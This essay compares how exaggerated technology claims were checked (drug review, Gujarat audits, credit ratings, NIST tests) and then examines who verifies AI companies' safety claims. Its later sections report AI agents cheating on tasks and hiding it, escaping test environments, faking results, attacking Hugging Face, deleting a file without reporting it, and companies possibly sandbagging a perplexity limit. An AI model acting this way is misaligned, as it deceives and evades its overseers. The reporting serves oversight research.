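The cuts went further than the evidence justified, because a method that fails today may work later with more data or computing power. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began translating with statistical patterns learned from Canadian parliamentary records, which existed in both English and French. Hardly anyone could have done this in 1966. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the cuts delayed progress. More money might have led to better methods sooner, or it might have paid for another decade of writing grammar rules by hand.

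### How long each correction took

| Case | Who gained | Who repeated the claim | What people decided | Who corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | Carriers and their suppliers | Officials, executives, the press | To lay fibre | Two researchers, later the crash | 20 months to a published estimate, some 5 years to general acceptance |
| Theranos | Holmes and early investors | Directors, Walgreens, the press | To invest and to rely on test results | Staff, a reporter, inspectors | 25 months from the Walgreens launch |
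| Cruise's crash | Cruise and General Motors | Early news reports | To let the cars keep driving | State officials, with help from another agency | 22 days |
| Machine translation | Research groups | Newspapers, funding agencies | To pay for research | An expert committee | Almost 13 years from the demonstration |

The times depend partly on the starting date. Theranos, for example, had been raising money for years before it sold a test at Walgreens. But the choice of date doesn't explain a difference as large as three weeks versus several years. California's officials could suspend a permit as soon as they knew what had happened, and a second agency had the missing facts. Odlyzko had good evidence but couldn't make carriers open their books. The translation committee needed less than three years once the funding agencies asked it to look, but they had waited a decade to ask, which caused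 most of the delay.

Insiders knew the truth early in at least three of the cases. Their response depended on what they risked by speaking out. The network engineers had little to gain from correcting a claim that brought them bigger budgets, while Theranos's lawyers threatened employees who spoke out.

### What famous failures can't show

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can show how an exaggeration spreads but not how often bold claims turn out to be false. Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate this problem in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) with an example about racehorses. Even if every champion ate oats, that wouldn't show that oats make horses fast, because the losers may have eaten them too.

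To include the losers, they studied 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had gone wild over them. They then tried out their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They found that a bubble is more likely when four conditions come together:

- nobody knows which companies will profit, or how
- investors can buy shares in companies that depend on that one technology
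- people can tell an exciting story about it
- many of the buyers are inexperienced

Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble don't include a technology's usefulness. They found a boom and bust in radio but no speculation in insulin, which saved the lives of children with diabetes. They also found technologies that met their conditions but never produced a bubble.

Part of Goldfarb and Kirsch's argument is circular. They call a rise and fall in prices a "bubble" only if it came with an exciting story and an influx of inexperienced investors, so those two conditions are bound to accompany bubbles. Their comparison of electric lighting in Cleveland and London is more persuasive, because both cities had the same technology but only London had a bubble, in 1882. In Cleveland, where Charles Brush lit a public square in 1879, a small group of wealthy businessmen financed his company, and its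 shares hardly traded. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in companies that used Brush's system, and had two weeks to pay.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) examined 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found that in 73% of cases, shares in the companies behind them rose and fell rapidly. Even so, investors who held the shares throughout the bubble did better than normal on average. Bubbles therefore seem to be a common side effect of important inventions, and a bubble is poor evidence that an invention is a fraud.

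A steep rise in prices is also an unreliable sign that a crash is coming. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2016) found 41 episodes since 1928 in which a US industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 22 of them, prices then crashed, falling by 40% or more within two years. Among industries that had beaten the market by 150 points, 81% crashed. These rates are less certain than they look because the episodes overlap, with the dot-com boom alone accounting for four. Sales growth didn't help predict which industries would crash.

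Studies of share-price bubbles don't cover Theranos or early AI, because neither had a public share price that could crash. Theranos never sold shares to the public, and early AI relied largely on government grants. These studies therefore can't show how often exaggerated claims mislead private investors or funding agencies.

Earlier booms show that a stock crash is weak evidence about what a technology can do. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Radios worked throughout this period. If Anthropic's shares lost nine-tenths of their value tomorrow, Claude would still find as many software flaws as it does today, and any dangerous model would remain just as dangerous.

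A boom can leave something useful behind. *The Bubble Triangle*, a chapter from a book on financial bubbles, notes that bubbles may pay for inventions that cautious investors would have refused to fund. Some of the ducts that telecom carriers buried around 2000 later held newer, better fibre.

Governments can react to a crash by holding back the technology. After the London bubble, gas companies encouraged Parliament to pass a law that slowed the adoption of electric lighting. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had electric light.

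## Which ways of checking claims have worked in other industries?

A crash corrects exaggerated claims only after great harm has been done. Some industries use other checks, such as requiring sellers to prove their claims in advance, having someone other than the company being audited choose the auditor, or testing products in a government laboratory. Researchers have measured the results of several such schemes.

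### Proof before sale

From 1938, companies had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, but not that it worked. Congress added a requirement to show effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies then needed "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from well-controlled studies, which usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

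The law also covered drugs already on sale. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate more than 3,400 drugs that it had approved on the basis of safety alone. Their makers recommended them for over 16,000 uses, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use and 1,051 ineffective (32% of those it had decided on). Another 167 cases were still open.

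A drug failed if nobody had good evidence that it helped, so some of the failed drugs may have worked. But passing was easy, since a drug with five recommended uses needed evidence for only one. Doctors had prescribed many of the failed drugs for years without noticing a problem. Patients often recover without treatment, so a doctor who sees one patient get better can't tell whether the drug helped.

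The FDA published its latest final decision, on tablets that combine two kinds of hormone, in May 2026, about 60 years after the review began. Five cases are still open, and companies may keep selling those drugs until the cases close. Companies therefore earn money from the delay, whereas they would lose money each month if they had to prove their claims before the first sale.

Reviewers can also accept weak proof. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes a panel that reviewed 14 studies of phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold remedies. The manufacturer had paid for most of the studies, and only a few showed any benefit, but the panel judged the drug effective. The drug stayed on sale for another 50 years before the FDA announced plans in November 2024 to withdraw its approval. Among newer drugs, 21 of the 210 therapies approved from 2018 to 2021 rested on studies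 that had missed at least one main goal, according to Medical Xpress' *1 in 10 new drugs don't achieve their main goals* (2023).

The 1962 law probably also kept some useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman counted about 40 new drugs per year before the law and 16 per year after it, though the number had begun to fall earlier. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from a website critical of the agency, cites his 1973 study and a later one that also found fewer new drugs and higher costs. Peltzman saw little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, and concluded that market forces had already been penalizing companies that sold them.

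The 1,051 failures count against that conclusion, because those products were still on the market. They don't refute it, since a rarely prescribed drug counts as much in that total as a popular one. The review is strong evidence that many sellers' claims lacked good support, but much weaker evidence that the law did more good than harm.

### Who pays for the trial

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published Andreas Lundh and colleagues' review of 75 papers that compared trials by funder. Trials funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 company trials would. Manufacturer-funded trials were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The data on side effects were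 too sparse to show whether funding made a difference.

The company trials did no worse on the usual measures of quality, so a reviewer who checked only their methods would have missed the bias. A company can get better results by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug, or by not publishing its failures. Some of the difference in results may not be bias, because companies try to test drugs they expect to succeed.

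In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured the effect of unpublished failures by comparing the FDA's files on antidepressant trials with medical journals. Companies had to report these trials to the FDA whether or not they published them. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had been positive, and only three were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) seemed to be successes.

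In medicine, researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts and state which result will decide whether the treatment worked. Leading medical journals made this a condition of publication in 2005. Registration is meant to stop researchers from hiding a trial or switching to a more flattering measure afterwards. AI companies can do something similar to the latter by choosing the best of many benchmark scores.

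Reporting has improved since then. Turner's team later found that, for four newer antidepressants, seven of 15 unsuccessful trials had appeared in journals as unsuccessful, compared with three of 36 in its earlier study. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a larger change in big, publicly funded trials on heart disease. Registration became standard for such trials in 2000. Of those published before then, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment had also improved, which left less room for a new one to help.

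A register does little if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. In 2015 and 2016 a team at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found that only nine had reported their results as planned. The others had left out planned measures or added new ones without saying so, even though all five journals had endorsed rules against this.

### Auditors who can't lose a client

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would have cost a careful auditor around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

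Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. All 473 eligible factories in two regions took part for two years. Chance decided which 233 of them would come under the new system, which had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees
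- independent engineers returned without warning to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'.

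Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty factories strongly influenced that average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

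Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them, at least in the worst cases. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity and water in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. As a result, the dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

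The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade if auditors and engineers began to collude.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom. Factories now pay a fixed price for their audits. An industry can therefore fund its own checks without choosing the checkers. However, J-PAL, a research network to which all four economists belong, doesn't report whether the statewide version worked as well as the experiment.

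The Gujarat auditors understated a danger, so their case is closer to a company's lenient test for weapons knowledge than to a boast about its product. Their readings were also easy to check, because a second engineer could take another reading in the same chimney and compare the two.

### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

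*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one charging issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a grade on average and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

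A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and found that ratings predicted defaults better once issuers paid for them. He argues that companies share more information with an agency they have hired. Both findings could be right, since an agency might have better information and still favour its client.

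The results were much worse for mortgage-backed securities, bonds repaid from many people's home loans. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of them between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the 2008 crash. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies' yearly revenue doubled to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, mostly from rating complex products like these. After house prices fell across the United States, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies.

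The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the system by pointing out that even in this market, bonds with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. The agencies had ranked the bonds roughly correctly. But investors who bought AAA bonds because they wanted almost no risk needed to know how safe those bonds were, not just that they were safer than other bonds. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model has the same problem if a test shows only that the model is safer than its rivals.

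Reputation is a poor safeguard against failures that are rare until many happen at once. Credit rating agencies could keep their reputations for years because highly rated bonds seldom fail in good times. By the time investors could see the mistakes in the ratings, they had already bought the bonds.

Going back to having investors pay wouldn't remove the conflict, because people who already own a bond also want it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which clients' investments biased participants' ratings. Another possibility is a system like Gujarat's. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that in 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study whether an independent body could assign agencies to complex bonds, and to set up such a system unless it found a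 better one. The commission reported in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but didn't adopt the idea.

### Separating advice from sales

Large banks help companies sell shares and employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. During the internet boom, analysts' pay often depended on their willingness to play down the risks of shares that their own bank was selling, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?*. In 2003 ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting cases, without admitting guilt. They also had to separate the two businesses, so that bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay and analysts could no longer help win banking clients.

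Analysts' forecasts of company profits became less optimistic after the settlement. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, set out to measure bias separately from accuracy, since a conflict of interest should push forecasts in one direction. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, the average forecast after the settlement was only 0.6% too high, and the median forecast showed no bias. But analysts at banks outside the settlement improved about as much, so other new rules and the memory of the crash may explain much of the improvement.

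Comparing banks that joined the settlement with those that didn't suggests that it deserves more credit. Analysts tend to recommend shares in companies that are clients of their own bank. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that this favouritism declined at the banks that had settled and persisted at the others. New analysts hired by the settling banks showed none of it, while both old and new analysts at the other banks did. The crash and the general rules affected both groups of banks, so they can't easily explain the difference.

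The banks still employ the analysts, and John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, called the settlement an "uneasy compromise", but it seems to have lasted. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, published about 20 years after the settlement, of analysts' top recommendations. The study found that the industry had improved, though not every investor had benefited.

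### Tests on hidden data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face-recognition software on photographs that the companies selling it have never seen. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, set out the procedure:

1. A company signs an agreement and sends NIST its finished software.
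2. NIST runs the software on a few sample images to make sure that it gives the same results as on the company's own computers.
3. NIST measures its speed, then runs it on private collections of images, such as police photographs.
4. NIST publishes the error rates next to those of other companies, including separate figures for different groups of people.

NIST doesn't allow the software it tests to learn from the test images or contact another computer. If it catches the software trying to connect, it stops all of that company's tests and deletes the company's reports. A company can enter new software only once every four months, partly so that it can't keep adjusting its product to the test. Meta, by contrast, could try 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

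These results helped to expose the false claims of IntelliVision, a Californian company whose software recognises faces for home security systems. It told business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market and advertised "zero gender or racial bias". But NIST's figures showed that its error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The Federal Trade Commission said in its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, that by December 2023 more than 100 other programs were better at recognising that two photographs showed the same person. The commission also alleged that the company had trained its software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the "millions of faces" it had claimed.

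IntelliVision settled with the FTC in December 2024. The FTC said the company would need "competent and reliable testing" before making such claims again. The test alone had not stopped the claims, since IntelliVision first submitted software in 2019 and kept advertising a lack of bias until early 2024. A customer who looked up the results could have seen that the advertisement was misleading, but it took a regulator with legal powers to end it.

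NIST's test has two further limits. Companies choose whether to enter and which version to send, so the product on sale may differ from the one tested. The test also relies on companies wanting a high score, which gives them a reason to send software that performs well. A company that hopes to show that its AI model can't help with weapons wants a low score, and hidden questions alone wouldn't stop it from submitting a version that performs badly.

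### Which evidence is strongest?

The table ranks the mechanisms by the strength of evidence that they changed what people did or reported. A mechanism near the bottom may work just as well, but nobody has tested it as carefully.

| Mechanism | Best evidence | What made it work | Use against rare, severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors with spot checks | Randomised experiment with 473 factories | Auditors couldn't lose a client, and someone repeated their readings | Good, if a second team can repeat the tests |
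| Separating advice from sales | Comparison of banks inside and outside the settlement | An enforceable order covering pay | Limited, because mistakes may stay hidden for years |
| Trial registration | Comparisons of older and newer trials | Someone checked the paper against the plan | Useful for revealing missing tests |
| Proof before sale | Review of some 3,400 drugs, with no comparison group | Companies couldn't sell until they had proof | Good timing, but trials can miss rare harms |
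| Blind common tests | Published results that contradicted advertising | Hidden data and few attempts | Limited, unless testers look for the worst cases |

Ratings paid for by the seller shouldn't be ranked as a success, though they may work tolerably for ordinary corporate bonds. Legal liability worked better than any other safeguard in the laboratory market for credence goods, but the software made the liability rule impossible to break.

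Proof before sale is the only one of these mechanisms that keeps a product off the market until somebody has checked it, which matters most when the first failure could be a disaster. But a test can be too small to catch rare failures. A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that kills one patient in 10,000, and a few hundred questions will probably miss an AI model's rare errors.

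A drug's side effects can stay hidden even after millions of people have used it, if the harm looks like a common illness. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors couldn't have seen this in their own patients, because many people have heart attacks without taking Vioxx. Regulators therefore need to be able to order further studies and withdraw approvals. The FDA's experience with old drugs shows that this can take decades.

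Spot checks can help before a rare harm has happened, but only if the inspectors check the testers' work. In Gujarat, inspectors could measure the pollution itself. Inspectors reviewing a test of an AI model's weapons capabilities can't wait for a real attack to find out whether the testers were right. They could instead repeat a random part of the test, try attacks on the model that the first team left out, and see whether they get further.

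## Who checks AI companies' claims today?

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. Outsiders, including government institutes, non-profits and companies that sell testing, check some of it. Six large AI companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. How much a checker can find out depends on which models it can use, who pays it, what it may publish, and whether it can insist when a company refuses.

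| Checker | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Public models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | The UK government | Terms largely unpublished | No |
| METR | Some internal models and records, by agreement | Donors, while companies provide free use of models | METR, after companies remove confidential details | No |
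| Epoch AI | Public models | Mostly grants and donations | Epoch AI | No |
| Gray Swan, a commercial tester | Released models | Its customers | Gray Swan | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet known | The company they audit | Not yet known | No |
| European Commission | Models on the EU market | The public | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Yes |

### Government testers

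The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need AI companies as customers, so it can publish results they dislike. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't disclose it when asked.

But AISI isn't a regulator. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it depends on the developer to supply the right version. Its first tests of Claude Mythos, for example, used a weaker version than Anthropic's partners received.

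The US government also relies on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 lets it spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced models for national security risks, but developers don't have to take part, according to Newsday (2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

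*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating these models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked for its release so that Congress could use it when writing its own rules. The government has good reason to keep test questions secret, since a company could train a model on them, but hiding which abilities it tests and what counts as failing is harder to justify. Without that information, a buyer who hears that a model went through federal review learns little about its safety.

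### Access by permission

METR has had unusually deep access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used these models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Tests of public models couldn't have supported METR's conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

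METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own posts. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report mentioned it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that a second exercise ran from August to October.

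The most detailed published terms come from METR's August investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- During their six days at OpenAI, the three investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning.
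- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- METR could describe the general terms, and OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public.
- OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100.

This arrangement gave METR a lot of evidence. When the investigators complained of gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more. But METR disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and admitted that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. US air accident investigators don't have this problem, because an airline can't refuse to let them in.

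Three people couldn't have read all the records, even with full access. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Gioino quotes Alan Chan of GovAI calling the tools "super, super unreliable".

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data as well as examine records. They could then test explanations for the behaviour, for example by rerunning a model with one instruction changed.

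### Testing from outside

Epoch AI has less access than METR but more freedom, since it tests models that anyone can use and no developer has to approve the results. Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, though it also accepts commissioned work. For many of its tests, it publishes the code and every answer the model gave, so a reader who doubts a score can check it for mistakes.

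Epoch AI tests each model with the same documented settings, which makes comparisons fairer but may not show a model's best performance. Strict scoring can also understate ability. On GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%, three older models scored 13% to 15% because they often gave answers in the wrong format. Epoch AI has no results of its own for models that companies use only internally.

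Some safety tests are riskier for outsiders because trying to defeat a model's safeguards can break the company's terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "safe harbor", a legal protection that would help outside evaluators test public models without first negotiating with the developer.

Gray Swan sells AI security and also publishes its own safety tests. It launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks:

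| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

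The differences are too large to ignore, but each figure is an average over 25 scenarios and can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8% (20/25). A good score on ordinary tasks also doesn't show how a developer's internal models behave. OpenAI's models lead this ranking, yet the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test without the usual safeguards.

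Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI, the company at the top of its table. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. This is a good reason for another organisation to repeat the test, though it doesn't show that the ranking is biased. Outsiders can't repeat it without Gray Swan's help, because Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so they don't end up in training data.

Even when the test tasks are private, a developer can write similar ones and train its models on them, and it has a reason to once customers choose models by their cheating rate. The training might make the models more honest in general, or it might only stop the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan looks for. Testing the models on new kinds of tasks would help show which had happened.

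### A speed limit based on perplexity

A company has more reason to distort a measure if a high score would stop it from building its next model. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

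Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the two tokens of a tiny passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

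The measure takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to decide which tasks matter. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work. For example, a company at the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

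Companies have reason to score high on most benchmarks, but a limit on AI ability would give them a reason to score low. A company could train its model to predict the test passages slightly worse while leaving its other skills intact. Keeping the passages secret would make this harder. Measuring the model before reinforcement learning begins would also help, but an inspector would need access to the company's internal versions.

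Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and a limit could bind Anthropic too. But he published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Others can test his argument without trusting him by giving a small public model more reinforcement learning and checking whether its skills improve faster than its perplexity. Perplexity might still be useful alongside tests of what a model can do.

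### Auditors by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord covers training as well as use, so it could apply to models before release.

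The original accord had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
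- By the same date, it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the standards are due. An auditor can still look for weak controls, but can't report whether a company meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. If each company writes its own standard, passing an audit will mean different things at different companies. The announced deadlines also don't include one for completing the audits.

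Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The same arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat until the regulator changed it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the published commitments don't require the company to show the findings to anyone else. An audit could therefore lead a company to fix its controls without helping outsiders judge its claims.

The accord's pledges are voluntary and create no new legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the White House task force on AI told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take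 responsibility will not be tolerated". The government may be able to shame a company that breaks its promise, but the accord doesn't authorize fines.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts, test a model and, if necessary, restrict its sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include refusing access for an evaluation and giving the Commission misleading information.

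Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month into Anthropic and OpenAI over their models' break-ins. The investigations could become an important test of these powers. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

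California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as one involving weapons advice or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also publish their safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

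The ban could cover statements that exaggerate a danger as well as those that play it down. But it exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption should therefore cover a company that missed a dangerous ability despite careful testing. It is less clear how a court would treat a company that sincerely believed the result of a hurried test.

California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. At the same rate, an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

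Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU and California both expect developers to assess serious risks but leave the method largely undefined. It is therefore easier for a regulator to establish that a company did an assessment than to show that the assessment was too weak.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none was law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and give them the access to internal models that METR now has to negotiate for.

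### Penalties for false AI claims

Older laws already forbid misleading investors and customers about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have used them mostly against smaller companies:

| Defendant | Regulator and year | Alleged false or unsupported claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
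| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Order to stop, no penalty |
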